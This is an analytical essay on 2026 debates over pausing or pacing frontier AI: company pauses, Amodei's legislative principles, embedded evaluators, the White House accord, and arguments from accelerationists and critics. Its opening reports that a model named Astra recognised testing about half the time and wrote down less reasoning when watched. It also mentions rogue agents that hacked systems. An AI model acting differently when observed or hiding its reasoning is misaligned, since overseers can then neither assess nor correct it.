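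Outside testers found that Astra, OpenAI's next major model, could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

The pauses show that companies sometimes slow down alone, although the payoff table suggests they never should. A two-week pause hurts a company far less than falling permanently behind, and another break-in could have hurt more than the pause. The table is a better guide to long slowdowns, which no company has tried. Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the two companies seemed to be competing to look safer without slowing enough to lose customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that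 the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

OpenAI paused again in September to work on safety and security, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of its founders, later wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that this had "a real competitive cost". They complained that they were making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

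### Amodei's three steps and the endorsements of 12 September

In January 2026 Amodei had still thought it fundamentally impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed, as Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, recalls. By 12 September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he had changed his mind. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up AI research, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents could do. He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen in strict order:

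1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators lasting access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking account of how hard it is to verify compliance.

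Embedded evaluators would help detect whether companies were meeting the terms of a conditional commitment. Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Anthropic promised to take this step whatever its rivals did. It could not take the second step, coordinating with other companies, alone. Amodei warned that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted companies to set voluntary standards together while governments worked on laws.

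Altman quickly agreed on "the need to pace the frontier", in the words of Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, and promised that OpenAI would also take the first step of admitting evaluators with employee-level access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support too, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. All three endorsed the general direction, but Musk's statement included no commitment from xAI.

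### Why Amodei rejects a pause, and what he would require by law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

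A pause would stop every developer regardless of its safety work, whereas pacing lets each one go as fast as its safety work allows. Axios reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described pacing as "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay. Pacing could still become a pause in practice if a regulator set a standard that no developer could yet meet, because frontier training would stop until one did.

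The five principles that Amodei proposed for legislation would give regulators that power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in some detail. They would apply only to frontier companies:

1. Risk assessment: companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
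2. Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed outside groups would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block a training run, a release or internal use.
3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement: after training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop further frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
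5. Pacing: regulators would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

The waiting period is the most concrete of these. If each model helps build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, however quickly the models work. Companies might try to avoid the wait by improving their models in many small steps, none of which counts as "much more capable". The pacing principle could be stricter, but Amodei left the thresholds for an agency to set.

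Reuters reported in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) that OpenAI's Pachocki wanted developers to agree on capability limits based partly on perplexity, and not to cross them until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so a lower score means better prediction. Developers would have to agree on the test text and how to divide it up, since both affect the score.

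Altman and Brockman adopted this approach in their statement of 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay appeared. They also called for limits on how intelligent AI should become relative to people, even if it is perfectly aligned. They rely on standards agreed between companies and give government no specific role, whereas Amodei thinks the rules must be compulsory because one company that ignored them could endanger everybody. The payoff table supports Amodei's view, because companies could agree on a limit without a government but would have little way to punish a rival that broke it except by racing too.

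### Anthropic's voluntary measures

Anthropic has started some of this on its own. It postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said the delay of at least six weeks was not a response to any incident, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory. He called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had also disclosed in October that it had delayed pre-training of a new base model for more than a month to protect it from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The two announcements may concern the same model.

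Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* also reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and begun moving over 100 more. The company has also delayed the general release of some frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

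Anthropic is also trying a voluntary waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will use the model only for safety and security research. Amodei admits this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants in law. He presents all the voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, which fits the logic of the payoff table but also means Anthropic can drop them.

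Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, supports several of the proposals but thinks they are too weak. A company could write a risk assessment that satisfied the law but revealed little, and tests achieve nothing unless somebody acts on the results. He also thinks Amodei has not explained why he believes Anthropic can build superintelligence safely, or how it would find out in time if it could not. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause by every relevant party, including China. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, so any case he made against it would have to rest on the benefits of AI and his confidence in its safety.

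### How much the embedded evaluators can see

The embedded evaluators are the part of the plan that has advanced furthest. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

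Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Days before the METR arrangement became public, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which weakens any system meant to reassure competitors.

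Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, whose methods draw on decades of experience. Krell expected the METR staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

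METR's access has still produced a finding that Anthropic might have preferred to keep quiet. After reviewing internal data and interviewing employees, METR's researchers estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence on commercial grounds, Diario TI reported, so outsiders could not fully check the estimate. A rival deciding whether to slow down would have the same difficulty.

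### Whether the companies mean it

Some people doubt that the companies want to slow down. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would suit it. More recently, some have suspected that the companies were advertising to investors. Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a share offering before Amodei's September essay, and OpenAI was reportedly preparing one too. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* welcomed the summer pauses but suggested that the companies could look like champions of safety without taking much initiative.

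Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and has argued for regulation even when people accused it of hype or of trying to capture regulators. OpenAI likewise points to what it gave up in its September pause. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it sets the company back in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

The timing of the share offering proves little. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares on 19 November and announced the six-week delay 11 days later, too late to affect the offering price. Its October filing had warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Such a warning would be unusual as advertising, although companies also list risks to protect themselves from lawsuits. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have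 moved them, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a serious sacrifice.

Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with Amodei's essays. In October, a draft bill from the company became public that would have overridden state laws on AI. In November, Amodei wrote that federal law should set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that whatever the essays recommend, Anthropic's lobbying has aimed at minimal oversight.

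## The case for pressing ahead

People who oppose a general slowdown rarely object when one company slows itself. David Sacks left his White House post in May 2026 but still co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers. He answered Amodei's September essay with "go ahead", according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic set the frontier, so they could slow it without new laws. They would also have a selfish reason to do so, because a company whose model enabled a serious cyberattack could face enormous lawsuits, and customers prefer predictable models.

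This is reasonable advice for a pause of a few weeks, but a longer one runs into the prisoner's dilemma. The threat of lawsuits also deters only harms that a company could afford to pay for. Sacks is less worried about such harms than Amodei is, and told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that the risks were manageable.

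Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, goes further. He put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero and said the industry should go as fast as it could, as Dina reported in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026). According to Soha's *Jensen Huang bác bỏ thuyết tận thế*, he argues that engineers can trace real faults to their causes and prevent them with sealed test environments and outside audits, whereas the probabilities people attach to doom have no scientific basis. He also cites alarming predictions that failed, such as AI replacing radiologists or quickly taking over 90 per cent of programming. The programming prediction is a poor example, since Claude already writes more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code. Huang also has a financial interest in the question, because a slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips.

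People who accept that AI carries some risk of catastrophe can still oppose a slowdown because they think it would give up a strategic lead, delay large benefits or entrench the biggest firms.

### Strategic advantage

Trump has made the strategic argument more often than anyone. He wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a post on 14 September 2026, reproduced in TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*. Two weeks later he told technology executives that "you're probably not going to have a second place", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. He repeated the slogan at a chip factory in Phoenix on 4 December.

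The argument behind the slogan is that very capable AI would speed up weapons development, cyberattacks, economic growth and AI research itself. The first country to build it could pull so far ahead that no other could catch up. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) quotes O'Reilly, a commentator, as saying Trump believes China would use AI as a weapon to "dominate the world". If that is right, a country that pauses while its rival continues may lose its independence as well as sales. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that Trump has also said winning would help address AI's risks, and his reasoning is presumably that the leading country could set the rules.

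Supporters of a coordinated pause can reply that the United States would stop only if China did, but Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join. The strategic argument also implies that any agreement would be harder to police. If racing alone were worth 100 in the earlier payoff table instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch a secret race about 98 per cent of the time to remove the incentive to cheat. Anyone who takes Trump's slogan literally should therefore want nearly perfect verification.

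The argument also depends on the lead lasting. CBS News noted that Chinese developers had rapidly closed the gap with American ones, which suggests that AI leads are short. Recursive self-improvement could change this, since the leader's AI would be building its successors faster than anyone else's could. But Amodei fears that this same process could outpace people's ability to control the results. A strong reason to expect a permanent lead is therefore also a reason to doubt that the winning country would control what it had built. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would not, so they see no benefit in winning. An opinion article, Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’*, makes the related point that the race itself is the danger if both powers are convinced that slowing down is too risky.

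Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told TechRadar that technology lobbyists had for more than a decade used China as a "boogeyman" to avoid regulation. That is a fair reason to be suspicious of their warnings about China, but the rivalry can be real even if lobbyists exaggerate it.

Amodei accepts much of the strategic argument but still wants to slow down. According to DT Next, he thinks slowing self-improvement from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little advantage, and he compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with a deterrent. The comparison works only if the cap leaves the two sides in roughly the same relative position, and a country that expected to overtake its rival would have less reason to sign.

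Trump's position has moved a little. On 19 November he was still rejecting global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day he said that he and Xi Jinping, whom he had just met in China, had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI because superintelligence "may be too super". He gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the two leaders wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions, and China's short official record of the meeting adds little, as jacquesthibs wrote in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

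In Phoenix two weeks later, Trump said people had to be "a little bit careful" with superintelligence and that whoever won it would win, according to RealClearPolitics' *Trump Warns* (2026). Two rivals can race and still agree on a few rules to prevent accidents that would hurt both. Meanwhile, Trump wants to sell China only older chips, which would slow China instead of the United States.

### The cost of delay

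Accelerationists want technology to develop as fast as possible because they expect it to solve more problems than it causes. The investor Marc Andreessen has called AI a "universal problem solver". Peter Thiel, another investor, is more guarded but thinks it could end decades of stagnation. If they are right, delaying AI would harm people, such as patients who die before it produces a cure for their disease.

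Some of the benefits have already arrived. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, as Mowshowitz's *AI #196* recounts. Medical benefits will probably take longer, because new treatments need clinical trials and factories. If AI added one percentage point to yearly growth, a year's delay would leave the world economy about 1 per cent smaller in every later year than it would otherwise have been. At the economy's present size, that is more than $1 trillion a year.

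A simple sum shows how much safety a delay would have to buy. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence, if it worked as intended, would prevent half of these deaths. Getting it a year later would then cost 30 million lives. Suppose also that a failure would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. A delay that lowered the probability of failure by *x* would save *x* × 8.2 billion lives in expectation, so the two sides balance when

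*x* = 30 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.37 per cent.

On these assumptions, a year's delay saves lives on balance if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.37 percentage points. A delay cannot remove more risk than there is, so anyone who puts the total risk below 0.37 per cent should oppose even one year. Someone who agrees with Huang that the risk is zero should oppose any delay.

The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

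| Assumption | Cut in risk needed, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| One-year delay, 30 million deaths averted a year | 0.37 |
| Superintelligence would avert all 60 million deaths | 0.73 |
| It would avert only 3 million, because treatments spread slowly | 0.04 |
| A 20 per cent risk remains after the delay | 0.29 |
| 100 billion future people also count | 0.03 |
| The delay lasts ten years | 3.7 in total |

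In the 20 per cent case, some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so waiting causes fewer additional deaths than it first appears. If the remaining risk is *q*, the break-even figure is 0.37 × (1 − *q*).

Counting years of life instead of lives also changes the break-even figure, because most people who die in a given year are old. It would fall to about 0.09 points if each person saved gained ten years and the average person lost 40 to extinction. But if superintelligence could also halt ageing, an 80-year-old would have as much to lose as anyone else, and the figure would return to 0.37.

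The length of a worthwhile delay depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and each year of work removes a tenth of what remains, the first year cuts it by 2 points and waiting stays worthwhile for 17 years. If each year halves the risk, waiting stays worthwhile for five years. If each year removes only a hundredth, the first year cuts the risk by 0.2 points and waiting is never worthwhile. By this calculation, very slow safety progress is a reason not to wait, even though it sounds like a reason for caution.

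The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI, made a more elaborate version of this calculation in a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only people now alive and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, ageing. In his simplest case, people have about 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept their risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 97 per cent.

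That figure compares building superintelligence with never building it, so it doesn't show whether to build it now or in five years. When Bostrom adds safety progress to the model, many of his cases favour moving quickly to a highly capable system and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. His analysis partly supports people who want to press ahead now, but not those who would never pause.

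In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and reached a very different answer, that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The two papers are consistent because he considered a different group of people in each, and no forecast about AI can settle which group should count.

Supporters of a pause who count only the living can accept the calculation and still argue that a one-year pause would cut the risk by far more than 0.37 percentage points, though that depends largely on what researchers could achieve in the year. Supporters can also argue that the figure of 30 million is too high, because PauseAI would let work on narrow medical systems continue and a pause would forgo only the cures that needed a more powerful general system. A further, moral objection is that a surgeon asks for the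 patient's consent, whereas a company building superintelligence would not have the consent of the billions of people it affected.

### Rules that entrench the largest firms

The third argument is that safety rules could favour established firms over new ones. Suppose compliance with a safety law costs $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Established firms may therefore welcome a rule that burdens their challengers much more than it burdens them. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends its regulator to its own interests.

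Since 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking this. In August 2026 he attacked a proposed body to test models before release, which he said Amodei and Hassabis both supported. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), he called it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He predicted that models would wait for approval, as drugs do, while China moved ahead.

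Some developers share Sacks's concern about power but not his politics. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, warned that a handful of powerful laboratories in one country could concentrate power further if they agreed on standards and limits. He opposed Amodei's idea of exempting them from competition law. Gomez has an interest in saying so because Cohere competes with the leading American companies, but such an agreement could also shut out companies like his.

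Another version of the argument concerns the power of governments more than that of companies. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a commentary hostile to both Anthropic and its safety-minded critics, points out that MIRI's proposed international agreement would gather AI chips into declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict some research. An unenforced halt would not reassure anyone, so supporters can hardly deny the need for such powers and have to argue that the danger from AI justifies them.

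Defenders of regulation reply that rules need not give large firms an advantage, because they can exempt small ones. Amodei's proposals of 30 November would apply only to the most advanced developers. A real pause might even help smaller companies, because they could catch up while the leaders were stopped. The capture argument is therefore much stronger against licensing, or against standards that the leading companies write themselves, than against a cap on everyone's capabilities. However, a cap would also stop a newcomer from overtaking the leaders, who would keep the customers and data centres they already had.

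Distrust of Anthropic has united people who otherwise disagree about AI. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before the company sold shares to the public. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They include Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos, and the programmer and entrepreneur George Hotz. Nate Soares of MIRI and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute also signed, as did PauseAI's founder and the Center for AI Safety, which announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

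This statement is not an accelerationist manifesto. Dellinger explained in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (2026) that Verdon fears Anthropic will use regulation to force safety requirements on its competitors, while many of the other signatories think Anthropic is not safe enough. They could all sign because the statement does not propose a policy. Soares wants governments to stop Anthropic and its rivals, which Verdon would presumably consider far worse than regulatory capture.

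### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Trump administration's alternative to a slowdown is for companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign.

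Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the reports.

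The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text says it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord names no common auditor or standard way of testing models. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

Under the accord, auditors are to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may build the next one, so the accord would not satisfy anyone who wants pacing, let alone a pause. But it does commit xAI and Meta to outside evaluation, which Amodei could not do by setting an example.

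Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Two weeks earlier, Greer had rejected self-regulation, saying that the public could not trust the industry to police itself. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies have promised to set up the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by the end of 2026. An oversight committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, the article says, which will be an early test of the accord.

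## Objections from safety researchers and from critics of extinction claims

Some opponents of a pause do not want a race to build AI. They include safety researchers who think AI could cause a catastrophe but expect a pause to make one more likely. They also include critics, many of whom study the harm AI does now, who think that talk of superintelligence misleads the public and serves the interests of AI companies.

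### The forum debate of September 2023

In September 2023, as the six months requested in the open letter ran out, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people working on AI risk publish, held a week-long debate about a pause. Nora Belrose, an alignment researcher, argued against a pause in a much-discussed essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*. She thought a pause would leave researchers with only weak models to study and might end in a sudden jump in capability. She also expected it to push research into secret laboratories and countries with looser rules.

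Belrose put the burden of proof on supporters of a pause, because governments do not pause most new technologies. One reader of the guest-post version replied that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe, so anyone who accepts that AI carries such a risk has already met most of the burden. Others said a short pause could be a stop-gap while governments negotiated a global one. Belrose answered that a global pause was very unlikely, and that calling a measure a stop-gap did not guarantee that anything would follow it.

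### Would the careful stop and the careless carry on?

The developers who care most about safety are the most likely to join a voluntary pause. This problem is similar to adverse selection in insurance, where the people most likely to claim are also the keenest to buy cover.

How much adverse selection matters depends on how much safer the careful developers are than their rivals. In an invented example, a careful developer has an 80 per cent chance of building superintelligence first and a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Its careless rival has a 30 per cent chance of causing one if it finishes first. The total risk is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 per cent. If the careful developer pauses alone and halves its own risk to 5 per cent, the total falls only if it keeps more than a 64 per cent chance of finishing first. If its risk was 25 per cent to begin with, halving it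 lowers the total as long as the developer keeps more than about a 23 per cent chance of finishing first. Adverse selection is therefore a weaker objection to pausing alone if the leading companies are nearly as dangerous as their rivals.

When the New York City Council asked in October 2026 how to weigh safety against competition with China, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, answered that misaligned AI is "everyone's adversary" and might one day be more powerful than China, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026).

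A pause that binds everybody avoids adverse selection. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, supported an agreement among countries and international corporations. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would accept some adverse selection at first. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the offer is serious, while governments try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. This limits the damage if talks fail, but a lead of only a few months would leave little time to negotiate.

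Amodei is the most prominent person who still makes the adverse-selection objection, which he applies to countries out of worry about authoritarian states. He is also the clearest example of someone changing position, although he now supports only pacing, not a pause.

OpenAI found its September 2026 pause costly, which gives the objection some support. However, it is not always obvious which companies are careful. Ya Libnan reported that Meta agreed to testify at the New York hearing, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google came only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not come even after a subpoena, three weeks after Musk had endorsed Amodei's essay.

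Adverse selection can also happen inside a company, because when worried employees leave, those who remain are less worried on average. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reported that two Anthropic employees, Jacob Coxon and Jon Benton, had resigned over safety within about two weeks of each other. Coxon's resignation may still have been worthwhile, because it alarmed far more people than he could have persuaded by staying.

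### The power needed to enforce a halt

Belrose opposed even a global pause. She feared that a world government strong enough to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny, which she considered an existential catastrophe in itself. *AI regulation is unsafe* argues that governments tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan developed the argument in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They think rivals can match frontier capabilities within months, so a government trying to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation would need ever stronger powers. It might begin with licences for new models, then restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, and eventually stop researchers from moving abroad. Kapoor and Narayanan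 ask supporters of such controls to say where they would stop.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite the US government's attempt to control encryption in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But Kapoor and Narayanan also note that terrorist attacks with dynamite helped to expand the FBI's surveillance, which Americans accepted.

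Supporters of a pause can reply that superintelligence would also concentrate power, in whichever company or government controlled it. They can add that halting the largest training runs would restrict far fewer people than the encryption rules did. MIRI cannot rely on this second argument, because its draft treaty would also restrict research.

The worry about government power over AI companies is reasonable, given the penalties in the Sanders–Casar bill. But the US government had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk with no pause in force, so rejecting a pause would not keep the government from using that power.

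### Could a pause become permanent?

Opponents in the 2023 debate feared that a pause on AI would last too long, because an official who lifts a pause takes the blame for any disaster, while few people notice the benefits they never received. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 and kept the ban for more than half a century, although the moratorium on recombinant DNA ended quickly.

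Suppose somebody thinks that never building advanced AI would be half as bad as extinction. Ignoring other costs, a pause that cuts the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points is then worthwhile only if it has less than a 10 per cent chance of becoming permanent. Few people would consider the loss half as bad as extinction if they counted only those now alive. Unlike extinction, a halt also leaves people who can change their minds, and legislators could make a pause expire unless they voted to renew it.

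The current bill has no such clause. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that one of its sponsors, Yassamin Ansari, was still asking for a pause and a ban together in November. Keeping a pause might be popular, since nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development in a poll cited in Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. The companies' own pauses in the summer of 2026 mostly ended within weeks, but a company under commercial pressure can restart whenever it likes, while a legal pause would need a government to act.

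### False alarms and political credit

On 8 September 2026 Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". A New York Times essay, which appeared in Romanian as Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, groups him with others who have issued apocalyptic warnings about the climate, Covid and AI. According to the essay, such warnings sound like prophecies even when the people issuing them are trying to prevent the outcome. If everyone is still alive in 2030, people may ignore a better-founded warning in 2035.

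A pause could waste political goodwill. If governments stopped frontier training for two years and nothing terrible happened, opponents would say the danger had been imaginary, supporters would say the pause had worked, and neither side could prove it.

The public did not stop listening after the 2023 letter, even though the companies ignored it and no disaster followed. Mowshowitz quotes polling by David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, from the weeks after Coxon's resignation, in which 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But the letter is only a partial test, because nobody paused and so the public lost nothing. People would probably be less forgiving of a false alarm that had delayed medicines or put them out of work. Their concern may also be shallow, because AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance.

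### The "Stochastic Parrots" authors in 2023 and 2026

The second group of critics rejects the warning itself. The 2023 letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that described language models as stitching together likely words without understanding them. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, quickly disowned the letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

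*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, argues that the harms are already here and come from the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. It calls on regulators to focus on the companies by demanding transparency, holding them accountable and preventing the exploitation of workers. Mitchell, who worked at Hugging Face, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

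That break-in did not change Gebru's or Bender's mind. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) describes people who fear superintelligence and people who welcome it as "two sides of the same coin", because both think powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that Gebru said on 1 October that the companies were marketing faulty systems as superintelligent and lobbying to regulate themselves, to avoid liability under existing laws. The companies had signed the unenforceable White House accord two days earlier, which supports her point about self-regulation.

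Gebru's account of the companies' motives is less convincing. In an interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic were using talk of danger as an excuse not to sell shares to the public, but Anthropic sold shares to the public two weeks later. Mowshowitz adds that the companies discourage current employees from discussing extinction, which would be odd if the warnings were marketing. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* avoids this problem by suggesting that the industry has come to believe its own myth. If so, insiders' sincerity would be poor evidence that their warnings were true, and journalists would be wrong to defer to them just because they build the technology.

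The technical part of the critique has held up less well. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which would not have been expected of a machine that only stitches together likely words. The result undermines the claim that the companies are merely exaggerating what their models can do, though it does not show that a system would escape human control.

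### Does extinction talk crowd out present harms?

Even if Gebru and Bender are wrong about superintelligence, they could be right that it distracts people. Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that the companies were in effect saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental damage and labour exploitation, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Gebru has since extended the criticism to talk of national security. She thinks such talk can remove decisions about AI from public debate and push problems such as algorithmic discrimination into the background, according to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*.

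In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. Among about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading headlines about catastrophic risks increased worry about catastrophe but did not reduce worry about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about readers, but it does not show how legislators divide their time.

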